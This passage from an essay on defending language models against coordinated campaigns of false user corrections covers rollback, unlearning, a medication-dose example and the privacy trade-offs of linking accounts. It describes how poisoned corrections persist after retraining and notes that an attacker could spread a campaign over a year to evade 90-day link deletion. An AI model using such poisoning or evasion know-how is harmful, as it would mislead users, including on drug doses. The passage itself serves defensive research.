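The evidence for filtering before training is encouraging but mixed. Ju and colleagues tested filters that helped against ordinary trolls but not against those who submitted only disguised abuse. Quarantine also depends on noticing the group in time, so it faces all the same difficulties with grouping claims.

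#### Rollback

A developer that notices too late can restore an earlier version of the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This removes everything the bad corrections did, as long as that version is older than the campaign.

Rolling a model back to undo false corrections loses more improvements when the campaign is slow. If an attacker submitted ten false corrections a week and the developer released a version every week, after ten weeks the last clean version would be ten weeks old, and restoring it would remove ten weeks of improvements. The developer would also have to delete the 100 false corrections from its data, or the next version would learn them again.

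#### Unlearning

Developers use unlearning to try to remove the effect of particular examples while keeping the rest of what a model learned. The surest way is to return to a saved version from before those examples and repeat the later training without them. This is probably practical when the false corrections entered during preference tuning, because the developer doesn't have to repeat the much longer first stage of training. But the developer needs a record of which corrections went into which version.

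Training the current model further on the truth takes less compute, but Tian and Rizoiu's experiment suggests that developers shouldn't rely on it. Later training restored the models' direct answers without repairing the decisions they based on them. In the medicine example, a retrained model might correctly say that the limit is 4 grams, yet still tell someone to take no more than six 500-milligram tablets a day instead of eight. The developer would need to test both direct questions about the limit and questions that require applying it.

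Some effects fade during ordinary training, including much of the planted preference for one company in Graf and colleagues' study. But both studies used planted text, not ratings, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a developer could remove a false correction. A developer also cannot take back answers the model has already given, and some users may have repeated those answers in good faith, including in later corrections to the model.

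### What linking users would reveal

Several of these defences require the operator to know which corrections came from the same person. This intrudes on privacy more than it would on Wikipedia, where edits are already public. Someone who corrects the dose of an antipsychotic may well take the drug. If the operator links that correction to others about tenancy law and a small town's bus timetable, it may learn who the person is and a good deal about their life. A leak or a court order could then expose them.

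FoolsGold has a similar drawback. The server must see each participant's update, so Fung and colleagues assume that the system doesn't use secure aggregation, a privacy technique that hides individual updates. A developer using FoolsGold would give up some of the privacy that is a main reason for using federated learning.

The operator could enforce the limit of three corrections with a narrower form of linking. It would turn each combination of account and claim into a secret code and count how often each code appears. One person's corrections of different claims would have different codes, so the counts wouldn't build up a profile of that person. But the operator then couldn't discover that the same 30 accounts had acted together on five unrelated claims, which would be much better evidence of a campaign.

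Deleting the links after 90 days, as Wikipedia does with connection data, would limit the harm from a leak, but an attacker could avoid detection by spreading a campaign over a year. Anthropic already unlinks ratings from user IDs before using them, so any search for coordinated accounts probably has to happen before that step.

The operator can also choose milder consequences for the accounts it flags. A detector that flags two innocent accounts for each abusive one is far too inaccurate to justify blocking anybody. It might be acceptable for excluding the flagged accounts' corrections of one claim from training, since the innocent people would still have full use of the service. However, the model could then miss a valid and important correction from one of them.

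An operator should usually check the claim before checking the users, partly because checking the claim needs no personal data. The operator can read the regulator's notice without looking up anyone's address or past conversations. If there is no notice and the corrections keep coming, the operator has a much better reason to find out whether the accounts are connected.
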